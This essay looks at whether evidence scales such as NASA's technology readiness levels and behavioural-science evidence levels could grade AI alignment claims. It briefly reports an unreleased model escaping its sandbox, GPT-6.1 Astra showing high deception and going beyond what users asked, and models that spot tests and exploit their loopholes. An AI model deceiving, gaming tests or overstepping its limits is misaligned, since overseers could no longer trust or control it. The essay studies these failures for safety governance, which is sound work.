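# Grading the evidence for AI alignment claims: readiness levels, clinical evidence ratings and proof labels

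## What would a scale grade, and what does alignment research claim?

An evidence maturity scale is an ordered set of labels that records how far people have tested or proved a claim or a technology. Engineers use the nine technology readiness levels (TRLs), which NASA devised for space hardware. Doctors who write treatment guidelines rate the certainty of the evidence for a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. Mathematicians label a statement a conjecture or a theorem, and some now add whether a computer has checked the proof. AI alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as intended, has no agreed labels like these, although AI companies now rely on its results when they decide whether to train or release a model. Whether one of the older scales could work for alignment research depends on what each scale grades and what alignment researchers claim.

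### Alignment results and the decisions that rest on them

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities discussed by more than 100 conference participants, defines alignment as creating or modifying AI so that it meets intended behaviour, goals and values. It adds that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), calls a system misaligned when it knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Its example is a model that gives confident answers that survive human scrutiny, even though the model knows they are wrong. The plan uses "knows" very broadly, to include even a bias instilled by training.

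The Google DeepMind plan has two lines of defence. Training should produce a model that does not pursue the wrong goals, and if training fails, monitoring and limits on access should keep the misaligned model from doing serious harm. An alignment method is any technique that serves either purpose or checks whether another technique has worked.

In 2026, evidence about models under development delayed both training and a release at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused training of its most capable ("frontier") models after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the sealed computing environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* raises another concern, citing preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might cross the company's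 "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity skills. That evidence is about capability, or what a model can do, and only indirectly about alignment.

The September case was about alignment itself. OpenAI dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, attributes the decision to concerns researchers raised during internal testing. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed what OpenAI regarded as high levels of deception. It also went beyond what users had asked without checking with them.

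On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued more generally that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment testing as part of internal deployment, the stage between research and public release.

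Other developers have made commitments too. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. These frameworks describe how the companies plan to manage risks as their models grow more capable. The companies lack a common way to tell a well-tested safeguard from one that is only promising. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) attributes much of the uncertainty about safeguards to a shortage of shared metrics for their maturity and real-world performance.

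Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma": acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. A scale would not remove the dilemma, but it would let policymakers act on weak evidence while knowing, and admitting, that it is weak.

### The five elements of a scale

A grade such as "level 6" means little until the reader knows five things about the scale behind it.

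The *object graded* is the thing being labeled, and it needs a narrow description. For example, a battery that has flown in orbit for years is a mature technology for use in orbit but is untried on the surface of Venus. The *property measured* is what increases as the label gets higher. On NASA's scale, reproduced in *Demonstrators for Industrial Cyber-Physical System Research* (2025), that property is maturity, which increases as tests move from the laboratory to conditions like those of real use, and finally to successful missions.

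The *rule for moving up* specifies what new evidence earns the next label. *SMART* (2022), a readiness method built around a European directive on network security, points out that designers can define the levels to document the work needed to take a technology to the next one. "Promising" and "very promising" are also ordered labels, but without a rule for moving between them, two people could give the same result different labels and neither would be wrong.

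The *grader* is the person, body or AI system that assigns the label, and the *gate* is a decision that may go ahead only above a stated grade. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* illustrates how the two work together, although it deals with dangerous capabilities and has no scale of evidence. A group of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends the safeguards that a capable model needs. The company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The gate is a commitment not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until OpenAI has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the "Critical" threshold, the gate applies during development, and OpenAI requires safeguards whether or not it plans to release the model. Much depends on what counts as "sufficiently", which a rule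 for moving up a grade would have to specify.

A scale can also do without a gate. Mathematicians are free to build on a conjecture, provided they say that they are doing so.

The three borrowed scales differ already in the first element:

| Scale | Object graded | Property measured |
|---|---|---|
| Technology readiness levels | A technology for a stated use | How close its tests have come to real operation |
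| Certainty of evidence | A body of studies on one effect | How much confidence the studies give in the estimated effect |
| Proof status | A single statement | How complete and how well checked its proof is |

An aircraft's autopilot could receive three different grades that are all correct, because each applies to a different object. The device may be at the top of NASA's scale after decades of flight. Studies of whether it prevents accidents may be few and poor, so the clinical evidence rating would be low. The theorem that its control loop is stable may have a machine-checked proof. Applying a scale to a new kind of object is therefore risky, and *SMART* reports that other industries got little benefit from NASA's levels when they adopted them unmodified.

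### Five kinds of alignment claim

Alignment researchers, for their part, make claims of at least five kinds.

One kind of alignment claim is that a model can misbehave in a given way. A recent example is OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.1 Astra showed high levels of deception in testing. A single well-documented case can establish that a behaviour occurs, but how often it occurs and whether it would occur outside the test are separate questions.

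Researchers also claim that a method reduces a misbehaviour. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods that reduced ten failures, among them deception and sycophancy (caving in to a user's stated belief), in small open models. A claim like this needs a comparison. For each benchmark *b*, a standard test, Chen and colleagues compute the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

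closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect score, so 0 means no change, 1 means a perfect score, and a negative value means training made the model worse. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network, and its typical claim is that an internal feature represents a concept. *Persona Vectors* (2025), for instance, reports patterns of activity in open models that correspond to traits such as sycophancy, and shows that amplifying a pattern can strengthen the trait.

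Theorists claim that a theorem holds. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that, under a stability assumption, an honest debater in a certain form of debate between two AI systems can win with about as much computation as its opponent uses. Shah and colleagues write that approaches with theoretical backing could give more general guarantees but may not be ready in time, while empirical ones come sooner, "with rough edges".

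Finally, a developer may claim that a whole system is safe to deploy. Sam Bowman of Anthropic describes such a claim in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. His team distinguished nine pathways to harm and wrote a couple of pages on each to argue that the risk was low. A few dozen smaller claims supported these arguments, such as claims about the model's alignment and about when monitoring would step in. A verdict on a whole system therefore depends on many claims of the other kinds.

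A single paper can also mix claims backed by evidence of different strength. Chen and colleagues report that their agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers on all seven failures for which the humans had proposed any. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the methods work. The humans had up to eight hours and no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not treat the result as a direct comparison. A single label for the whole paper would either overrate the comparison with humans or underrate the methods, so each claim needs its own label.

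### Steps with an order but no distances

Bowman's few dozen claims raise the practical problem of how to combine many grades into one. Averaging them would be wrong because these scales are ordinal, meaning that they put levels in order without fixing the distances between them. Level 6 is higher than level 3 but does not represent twice the maturity, and moving from level 3 to 4 may take a month while moving from 6 to 7 takes ten years. Any other increasing series of numbers would label the levels equally well.

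Averages of levels are meaningless because the levels can be renumbered in any way that preserves their order. Suppose one laboratory has two methods, at levels 1 and 8, and another has two at level 4. The averages are 4.5 and 4, so the first laboratory seems to be ahead. If we replace each level with its square root, the order stays the same, but the averages become about 1.9 and 2, which puts the second laboratory ahead even though the methods haven't changed. For the same reason, it is meaningless to say that a field has advanced by 0.7 of a level in a year.

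Engineers avoid this problem by breaking a system into components and giving the whole system the lowest level found among them, as *A Sociotechnical Readiness Level Framework for the Development of Advanced Nuclear Technologies* (2024) explains. The minimum depends only on the order of the levels, so renaming them doesn't change the result. This rule suits a machine that fails when any one part fails, but it suits AI safety less well where safeguards back each other up, as in the Google DeepMind plan. Strong monitoring might make up for doubtful training, but it would not raise the system's grade.

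Benchmark scores, unlike grades, have measurable distances between them. A method that moves from 0.2 to 0.4 on Chen and colleagues' measure closes as much of the gap on that benchmark as one that moves from 0.6 to 0.8. Chen and colleagues combine the scores with a geometric mean (multiply *n* scores and take the *n*th root), so a method that scores at or below the baseline on even one benchmark gets zero overall. Converting such scores into grades loses the distances between them, so anyone who does this should keep the scores alongside the grades.

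### Maturity, truth, importance and safety

People may also read too much into a single number. Maturity is how far people have tested or proved a claim. It is separate from truth (whether the claim is correct), importance (how much depends on it) and safety (whether the expected harm from a system is acceptably small). A theorem is true before anyone proves it. A method that stops chatbots from overusing exclamation marks could pass every test on every model and earn the top grade without mattering much to anybody. Stronger evidence that a model deceives people makes that claim more mature, but it also gives more reason to think the model is unsafe.

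Engineers who ran into this confusion have mostly responded by adding scales. According to the same sociotechnical framework, nuclear technology now has separate levels for regulatory and market readiness in addition to the technical ones. *RAIL* (2026) describes a similar shift in AI. A European Commission project plotted the readiness of AI applications against their generality, and only narrow applications reached high readiness. Another group required data audits and legal compliance before technical work, because technically mature AI projects kept failing in operation.

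Song and colleagues define verification as justifying the belief that a system meets its specification, which is the definition of how it should behave. They define validation as ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet the needs of users, developers or society. A system can meet its specification and still do harm that nobody thought to rule out. Validity is how well a test measures what it is meant to measure, and alignment research has a difficulty with it that battery makers do not. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, more tests of the same sort would make the evidence look more mature without showing how the model behaves in use.

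## How do technology readiness levels work, and do they predict trouble?

NASA needed technology readiness levels because it had to commit money to spacecraft years before launch, often with parts that had never flown.

### From a readiness review to nine levels

*From NASA to EU* (Héder, 2017) traces the readiness scale to 1969, when NASA was planning a space station to follow the Apollo programme and its planners proposed a "technology readiness review". Aircraft already went through a flight readiness review to check that they were fit to take off. The new review would come much earlier, to check whether engineers could develop the planned vehicle at all. NASA never built that station, but it went on to develop a scale of readiness levels. The *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020) from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, dates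 the first seven-level scale to 1974, although NASA did not formally define the levels until 1989.

Three NASA officials, Stanley Sadin, Frederick Povinelli and Robert Rosen, set out the definitions in a paper. Until then NASA had developed technology to order for large programmes such as Apollo. The three officials proposed that it also develop some technology without a particular mission in mind. Mission managers would then need a way to judge hardware that had never flown. Handoffs from research projects to missions had often failed. Héder recounts that NASA managers compared the failures with the successes and found that the successful projects had brought their technology close to flight readiness. The seven levels replaced four vaguer labels ("basic research", "feasibility", "development" and "demonstration"), and the highest level described a system that had proved adequate in space.

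The 1989 paper required different readiness levels for different kinds of component. Electronic circuitry could join a mission at level 5, after ground tests in a simulated environment. A propulsion system had to reach at least level 6 and preferably level 7, which meant a test in space. This separated how much evidence a component has from how much a component of that kind needs. Later users of the scale, including the European Union's research funders, dropped the separate requirements.

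John Mankins, also of NASA, added levels 8 and 9 in the late 1980s. His 1995 white paper discussed each level and gave examples.

| Level | NASA's definition, shortened | In plain terms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles observed | Scientists have reported the effect that the technology would use |
| 2 | Concept or application formulated | Someone has worked out a use for it, on paper |
| 3 | Proof of concept | Calculations and first experiments suggest that the key function works |
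| 4 | Component validation in the laboratory | Rough versions of the parts work on a bench |
| 5 | Component validation in a relevant environment | The parts also work under the stresses that matter in use |
| 6 | Prototype demonstration in a relevant environment | A model of the whole system or subsystem works under those stresses |
| 7 | Prototype demonstration in space | A prototype works in the place where it will be used |
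| 8 | Actual system "flight qualified" | The finished system has passed its tests |
| 9 | Actual system "flight proven" | The finished system has done its job on real missions |

A relevant environment reproduces only the aspects of real operation that could make a technology fail, and GAO derives it separately for each technology. For a circuit bound for orbit, it might include radiation and vacuum but not weightlessness. GAO warns that organisations often define "simulated", "relevant" and "operational" environments differently.

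GAO's *Best Practices* (1999) illustrates the levels with an imaginary aircraft radio. The radio reaches level 3 when studies and tests of a few elements, such as a circuit, support the idea. At level 5, hand-wired parts on a sheet of plywood work like a radio but don't look like one. The radio reaches level 6 when a generic model works in a laboratory. For level 7, engineers put the parts in a case close to the final design and fly them on a substitute aircraft. Level 8 requires the final radio to work in the cockpit of the intended aircraft, alongside the other equipment. The radio reaches level 9 after several successful test missions.

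The later steps usually cost far more than the early ones. Héder summarises Mankins as saying that costs multiply from level to level and peak at level 8. In 2008, a chief scientist at Boeing looked back at the company's projects and concluded that most had reached TRL 6 before Boeing had committed 10% of the total funds.

### How an assessment works

GAO divides an assessment into five steps. In the first, the programme manager drafts a plan and recruits a team, generally three to five specialists from outside the programme. The plan sets the definitions, what evidence will count and how the team will handle dissent.

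The team then chooses what to grade, limiting itself to critical technologies. A component counts as one if it is new or used in a new way, and the system needs it to meet its requirements on time and within budget. To find these technologies, the team works through the programme's work breakdown structure, a hierarchical list of everything the programme has to deliver, and records why it selected some and left out others. Selecting too many draws money away from the technologies that most need work. Decision-makers don't see the full technical risk if the list is too short, as GAO found with the US Navy's list for its Columbia-class submarine.

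In the third step, grading, the team and the programme manager agree on the evidence that would demonstrate each level. Before assigning a level to each critical technology, the team checks that the test hardware and environment were acceptable and that the results are sufficient. The fourth step is a report, which includes any dissenting views and management's written response to the grades.

The last step is to use the report, often at a gate. In US defence procurement the main gate is Milestone B, where a programme enters engineering and manufacturing development and the government commits a large amount of money. By law, a major programme cannot pass until the responsible official certifies, after an independent review, that its technology has worked in a relevant environment. That corresponds to TRL 6, though GAO prefers TRL 7. If a technology falls short, the manager can keep developing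 it, switch to a more mature alternative, or ask the users to relax their requirements.

The experts GAO consulted say a grade stays valid for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes. Grades can also fall. When the US government committed to a new series of weather satellites, only one of 14 critical technologies was mature, and further testing by the contractor showed that one technology was less mature than people had thought.

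### Proven technology in a new use

A technology with a long record of success can still need a new assessment. GAO calls such technologies "heritage technologies" and treats their record as evidence only for the conditions in which they have worked. A heritage technology may become critical again if designers change its form, fit or function, if it will operate in a different environment, or if its manufacturing process changes. An appendix to the National Academies' *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program*, adapted from Mankins's white paper, applies the same rule to upgrades. A new engine for a reusable launch vehicle that already flies at TRL 9 has to start again at a lower level.

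Experienced teams can find this rule hard to follow because familiar parts don't look risky. In 2002, GAO found that the US Army had overestimated the maturity of the technologies in Crusader, a new artillery system, and had failed to identify all the critical ones. The Department of Defense attributed the omission partly to the Army's long experience with some of the technologies.

### GAO's cases from 1999

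The best-known evidence that low levels lead to trouble comes from GAO's 1999 report, which examined 23 technologies. Four came from commercial firms and 19 from five weapon programmes. GAO asked the managers of each technology to say what level it had reached when it entered product development, and then looked at what happened to the product. The report gives full results for four products:

| Product | Levels at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
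|---|---|---|---|
| Comanche helicopter | 3 (avionics, infrared sensor, helmet display); 5 (engine, rotor) | 101% | 120% |
| Brilliant anti-armor submunition, a weapon that locates tanks by sound | 2 (acoustic sensor); 3 (four other technologies) | 88% | 62% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 (solar cells) | None | None |
| Ford Jaguar car | 8 (cruise control, voice controls) | None | None |

The pattern is striking, but it rests on only four products, and GAO did not choose its cases at random. It picked the commercial firms because they were known for developing advanced products quickly, and it deliberately included weapon programmes both with and without problems. The managers also graded their technologies in retrospect, and those who knew a project had gone badly might well have remembered its technology as less mature than it had seemed at the time.

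Both successes in the table are commercial and both failures are military, but two other weapon programmes are evidence against blaming military purchasing for the difference. The Virginia-class submarine and a Marine Corps amphibious vehicle started with mostly mature technologies, and both had so far stayed within 15% of their cost and schedule estimates. GAO left them out of the table because it was too early to report final results.

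GAO cautions that immature technology was only one of many reasons for the Comanche helicopter's overruns, and that officials had also changed the programme's scope, funding and pace to make it affordable. The 101% therefore doesn't measure how much starting at level 3 adds to costs.

A comparison within the Comanche programme gives stronger evidence. The engine and rotor, which started at level 5, caused fewer problems and contributed little to the overruns. The avionics and infrared sensor started at level 3, and about ten years later neither had got past level 5. Because all four technologies belonged to the same programme, cuts to its overall budget are less likely to explain the difference. In the submunition programme, the Army did not build a prototype of the acoustic sensor until more than six years after the programme began, and officials blamed the overruns at least partly on unknowns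 about the new technologies.

Good management may explain part of the pattern too. Hughes postponed its satellite until the solar cells were ready, which took more than ten years. Ford's Jaguar team turned down a night-vision system because it cost too much, even though it had reached level 8. Organisations that can wait for a technology or reject it probably run their projects well in other ways, so a high level at launch may partly be a sign of good management.

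GAO recommended that the Department of Defense require something like TRL 7 before it commits to developing a weapon, and the department generally agreed. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) still reports that some fast-track programmes began with technology that needed more time, which slowed delivery. GAO recommended that such programmes start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the department again agreed.

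### Statistical tests

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, tested the link on 28 NASA programmes. They measured how far each one overran its first schedule:

slip = (final duration − first estimate) / first estimate

Programmes that started at TRL 4 slipped by 78% on average. The averages for TRL 5, 6, 7 and 8 were 57%, 20%, 19% and 7%. Dubos and colleagues fitted a curve to these figures:

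average slip = 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL)

On this curve, the expected slip falls by about 43% with each extra level. The curve has an R² of 0.94, meaning that it accounts for 94% of the variation, but only the variation among five averages, which don't show how much individual programmes differ. At every level, even TRL 4, at least one programme finished almost exactly on schedule, while the curve for the worst cases is about two and a half times as high as the curve for the averages.

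The study also averages ordinal levels, which makes its grades questionable. Dubos and colleagues weighted each component's level by its cost, then rounded the programme's average down to a whole number, so 4.62 became 4.

Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, re-examined the study's claims. According to *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014), Conrow ran a new regression on data from Lee and Thomas, whose NASA figures the original study had used. It gave an R² of 0.26, so the readiness level accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in schedule change. Conrow also repeated the original calculations, adjusting for the small number of data points, and got an R² of 0.52 in one case and 0.02, which means almost no relationship, in another.

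El-Khoury and Kenley also looked at how long 19 aeronautical technologies at NASA took to mature. Up to TRL 5, the standard deviation of the time remaining until TRL 9 was more than ten years. At TRL 6 it fell to 5.6 years. The fall seems to support a gate at about TRL 6, but most of it comes from one technology, the tiltrotor (rotors that swivel so an aircraft can take off like a helicopter), which took 22 years to get from TRL 5 to TRL 6. The sample also contains no abandoned projects. Some fall is inevitable anyway, because a technology with fewer steps left has fewer chances of delay. As El-Khoury and Kenley point out, risk can decline in this way even if the level doesn't measure risk.

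A larger study has a different weakness. *System Maturity Estimation During Program Execution* (Kamp and Malalla, 2019) analysed 151 observations of 48 major US defence programmes. Programmes rarely publish their readiness levels, so Kamp and Malalla inferred them from the tests each programme had completed. Programmes with lower levels had bigger schedule slips, a statistically significant link (p = 0.001). This could mean that immature technology causes delay, or that delayed programmes had completed fewer tests, which would automatically lower their inferred levels.

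Kamp and Malalla also cite a 2014 comparison by Bailey and colleagues of readiness assessments and the engineering work behind them. The engineering work was a statistically significant predictor of quality and programme performance, but the assessment was not. If that is right, a programme gains little from an assessment that doesn't lead anyone to do more engineering.

The evidence suggests that programmes starting with immature technology tend to run later, but the level is a poor guide to how late any one of them will be. Planners can allow for this by forecasting a range. Dubos and colleagues calculate that a programme starting at TRL 6 with a 30% schedule margin still has an even chance of overrunning, and that a 43% margin cuts the chance to 20%, provided that slips follow a bell curve. Schendt (2022), in *Using TRLs to Predict the Future*, similarly uses historical TRL data to simulate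 a risk-adjusted schedule for US nuclear weapons programmes.

### Difficulty, integration and risk

Levels predict so poorly partly because they record only what engineers have already done. El-Khoury and Kenley note that a technology at TRL 6 may have a long and costly development ahead of it, while one at TRL 2 may have an easy path. In their NASA sample, technologies that moved quickly through one early step tended to move quickly through the next, with a correlation of 0.91 between the times for the second and third steps. But the time from TRL 6 to TRL 7 had almost no correlation with the time for any of the first three steps. El-Khoury and Kenley suggest that this may be because a technology changes hands after TRL 6, when it leaves the research laboratory.

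Some researchers have tried to put distances between the levels. Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL) scale using NASA mission data*, turned to the costs of past missions because the steps are unequal and can vary between technologies. Conrow asked experts to compare the maturity of all 36 pairs of levels and fitted a formula to their answers:

adjusted level = 0.346 + 0.012 × TRL³

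This puts TRL 9 at about 9.1 and TRL 6 at 2.9. El-Khoury and Kenley object that "three times as mature" has no clear meaning. They would instead ask the experts about something measurable, such as the odds of meeting a schedule.

Some engineers separately rate how hard it will be to reach the desired readiness level. GAO describes a five-level scale for this, the Research and Development Degree of Difficulty. A more detailed method, the Advancement Degree of Difficulty, estimates what work remains, what it will cost, how long it will take and how likely it is to fail.

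Levels for separate components also give little indication of whether the components will work together. The contractor for Comanche's avionics struggled to get several modules to run at the same time within the limits on size and weight. Engineers have responded with integration readiness levels, which they combine with TRLs into a single score for the whole system. El-Khoury and Kenley criticise that score because it adds up ordinal levels and ignores how critical each component is.

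Risk combines the probability that something goes wrong with the consequences if it does. A low TRL can suggest that an overrun is likely, but it gives little idea of its size. Two components at TRL 5 have the same grade even if one lights the cabin and the other keeps the aircraft in the air. GAO therefore says that a readiness assessment does not assign a risk level, which requires a separate risk analysis. Programmes can still consider consequences when they decide what level to require at a gate. Defence officials who had used the scale told GAO that a programme might accept a lower level than usual if it had plenty of time and money, and might demand a higher one if the whole product depended on that technology.

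## Could readiness levels grade research claims, and alignment methods in particular?

NASA built its readiness levels for hardware, but alignment researchers mostly produce findings about how models behave. During the COVID-19 pandemic, behavioural scientists tried to adapt the levels to findings about human behaviour, and some of their colleagues objected.

### Evidence readiness levels for behavioural science

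In April 2020, 42 academics published a list of ways behavioural science could help governments respond to the pandemic. They suggested, for example, that trusted local leaders deliver health messages and that officials warn people about misinformation before they come across it. *A synthesis of evidence for policy from behavioural science during COVID-19* (Ruggeri, Stock and colleagues, 2023) reports that the list received more than 3,000 citations in two years and that governments explicitly drew on it for their pandemic strategies.

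Another group, most of them psychologists, doubted that the field was ready to give such advice. Many of the field's studies had tested students in rich Western countries and recorded their answers to questionnaires rather than their behaviour. Independent teams had replicated few of the findings. The group proposed nine "evidence readiness levels" modelled on NASA's.

Researchers reach level 1 by defining the problem together with the people who will have to act on the results. At level 2 they ask people in the target setting how local conditions might change the effect. Level 3 is a systematic review of existing studies, with checks for publication bias (journals' preference for positive results). At level 4 researchers check that their measures work in the target setting, and at level 5 they weigh possible harms against benefits. Level 6 is a pilot study. Levels 7 and 8 are tests on varied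 groups of people, first where little is at stake and then where more is. Level 9 is use in the real setting. The group regarded advice at level 3 or below as an educated guess and wanted something like level 7 before advisers spoke with confidence.

These levels are mostly research tasks, while NASA's are mostly test conditions, which makes some findings hard to place. If a large field trial showed a clear effect but nobody had done the review at level 3, it isn't obvious what grade the finding should get. *Standards for evidence in policy decision-making* (Ruggeri, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) avoids this difficulty with a five-level scale, from theory alone to proven impact, on which a finding can skip levels.

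They also applied their scale to a live case. The British government had at first delayed restrictions, partly because it feared "behavioural fatigue", the idea that people would tire of the rules. More than 600 behavioural scientists signed a public letter asking it to reconsider. Ruggeri, van der Linden and colleagues thought experts would have put the evidence for fatigue between levels 2 and 3, well short of replication.

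One of their co-authors was James Green, then NASA's chief scientist. In 2021 Green and other colleagues proposed a seven-level scale for claims of life beyond Earth. At the first level, scientists have detected a possible sign of life. The claim then moves up largely as they rule out other explanations, such as contamination of the sample or chemistry that can happen without life, and find independent evidence. The idea suits alignment research because a model's good behaviour in a test can also have more than one explanation.

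### Can a decision wait for a high grade?

Critics of the evidence readiness levels objected mainly to the comparison with rockets. *On the alleged unsuitability of behavioural science for fighting COVID-19*, by the head of a team that does behavioural research for governments, points out that NASA can postpone a launch until it trusts the technology, but policymakers in a crisis can't wait. Policymakers must also consider values and public acceptance, which no grade of evidence covers. In the writer's 15 years of experience, policy discussions were about whether there was time and money to gather evidence at all, and rarely about how robust a method was.

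*Behavioural science is not good enough for building rockets* (Białek, Kowal and a colleague) uses vaccines to separate two kinds of decision. Regulators can hold a vaccine back until it meets a high standard, because people will not inject random products in the meantime. But once a vaccine exists, governments have to decide whether to make it compulsory, voluntary, or the default unless people opt out. They have to choose even if they lack good evidence, so weak evidence is better than intuition.

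Białek and Kowal's group also notes that a policy, unlike a rocket that either flies or doesn't, can work a little and still save many lives. They think failed policies seldom backfire, and cite a set of 194 replications of psychological studies in which significant results in the original direction outnumbered those in the opposite direction by 25 to 1.

These are good arguments against requiring a high grade before acting in an emergency, but weaker arguments against grading itself. A government choosing among three policies today can still prefer the one with the best evidence and plan to test it further. The claim that policymakers have no use for a nine-point scale is a bigger problem for the scale's supporters, but it rests on one adviser's experience.

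AI developers face both kinds of decision. They can postpone a release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, so a gate makes sense for releases. But a company training a model has to choose some way of training it, even if it chooses to leave out alignment training. If no method has reached level 7, the company needs to know which one has the best evidence so far, and a rule requiring level 7 would not help it choose.

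The point about harmless failures applies less well to alignment methods. A health message that fails usually leaves people where they were, but a failed alignment method may leave them worse off because they will trust the model with more than they otherwise would.

### How the doubted advice fared

Ruggeri, Stock and colleagues later split the April 2020 advice into 19 claims and searched for research on them published by mid-2022. Two teams assessed 747 articles. One had 33 reviewers who had helped write the advice, and the other had 39 outsiders. The reviewers rated the best evidence for each claim on a five-level scale, from opinion only to wide testing in the real world, and recorded the direction and size of the effect.

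Both teams found support for 16 of the 19 claims. They found no effect for two, and no one had properly tested the claim that "physical distancing" is a better term than "social distancing". The effects were small for ten of the supported claims, medium for five and large for one. None of the advice consistently backfired.

That looks like a good result for the advisers, but the picture changes when we sort the claims by the kind of evidence behind them:

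| Best evidence available | Claims | Supported | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys, laboratory or online experiments | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| At least one field study | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Theory and opinion only | 1 | – | – |

Every claim tested only in surveys or laboratories was rated as supported. (The article's text gives 13 such claims, but its detailed tables list ten.) The two claims that failed, one about messages that stress the benefit to the recipient and one about messages on protecting others, had both been tested in the field. A third claim, about appeals to social consensus, counts as supported because of online experiments, although the effect did not appear in a field study. The numbers are too small to prove much, but they fit the critics' worry that results may not hold in real conditions.

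Some of the claims were also easy to confirm, because "can be effective" is true if a message works somewhere. After the review, Ruggeri, Stock and colleagues reworded many claims more narrowly. For instance, they limited the claim about misinformation to people's intention to get vaccinated, and noted that nobody had shown an effect on actual vaccination.

Collins (2023), in *Behavioral science policy recommendations early in the pandemic were LARGELY CORRECT*, praises the original list as sober but warns against treating it as typical of the field. In February 2020 Cass Sunstein, who co-wrote both the original list and the later check, wrote that many people were more frightened of the virus than they had reason to be. He drew on an experiment in which 156 students faced electric shocks. Four weeks later he was calling for great caution. A claim about a pandemic based on an experiment with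 electric shocks would get a low grade on any of these scales, and in that case the grade would have been a useful warning.

The check does not settle the original dispute, because it tested whether the advice turned out to be right. The critics had complained that nobody could have known that in April 2020, and advice can be immature even if it is correct.

### Readiness scales made for AI

Engineers and AI researchers have adapted the levels to AI more directly. *Technology Readiness Levels for Machine Learning Systems* (Lavin, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines levels from 0 to 9. A project at level 0 is an idea with some mathematics. At level 1, researchers run small experiments, perhaps on artificial data, and may write quick, untidy code. Level 2 requires a testbed that closely imitates real conditions, and a written list of requirements with ways to check them. By level 4,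 the team has to use real data from the intended application. At level 5, researchers hand the project over to product engineers, and many projects stall there.

The reviewers also change from level to level. The head of the laboratory alone can pass a project at level 0, and fellow researchers review it at level 1. Engineers join at level 3, and product managers usually first see the work at level 4. A project must pass each review to advance, and it can go back to an earlier level. This is more useful to a research group than a number, because everyone knows who has to be convinced next and of what. But Lavin and colleagues designed the scale for products with a purpose that can be written down and checked. It is harder to write a checkable requirement for "never deceives its users" than for "finds tumours in these scans".

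To assess national security systems, Browne, Pike and Bailey (2024), in *A Proposed Framework for Artificial Intelligence Safety and Technology Readiness Assessments*, add five criteria to NASA's technology readiness levels (TRLs): alignment, justified confidence (enough testing to warrant trust), governance, data readiness, and the readiness of the people who will use the system. In their hypothetical examples, systems with high TRLs often fell short on the new criteria. The examples explain the idea well, but they can't show how often real systems would fall short.

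Browne and Bailey (2025) develop the argument for military systems in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*. A model might reach TRL 7 by working in a field demonstration and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. For example, an image recognition system trained mostly in daylight may stop working at dusk. They therefore set a minimum standard that a system should meet on each criterion before deployment. Commanders might accept a known, partial shortfall when the need is urgent, but a low score on alignment or confidence should stop deployment.

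In Browne and Bailey's test, a system counts as aligned, roughly, if experts try many scenarios and find no violation of the stated limits. They admit that complete assurance is probably impossible and that "aligned enough" is partly a value judgement. They also restrict the framework to narrow systems, such as target recognition and route planning. Experts may be able to list most of the scenarios that matter for such a system, but this is much harder for the general-purpose models that most alignment researchers now study.

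Both proposals grade a whole system, with alignment as one requirement. Neither grades the method that produced the alignment, so a developer could not use either one to choose between two training methods.

### RAIL and its caps

*RAIL*, which also introduces an automatic classifier of the same name, combines three earlier scales into a nine-level "Unified AI Readiness Level". The main ladder depends on where the AI has been shown to work. Level 3 means it has worked on benchmarks or in simulations, level 5 on real data from the intended use, and level 7 in a pilot in real operation. Level 9 requires sustained operation with monitoring, so a launched product that nobody monitors gets at most level 8.

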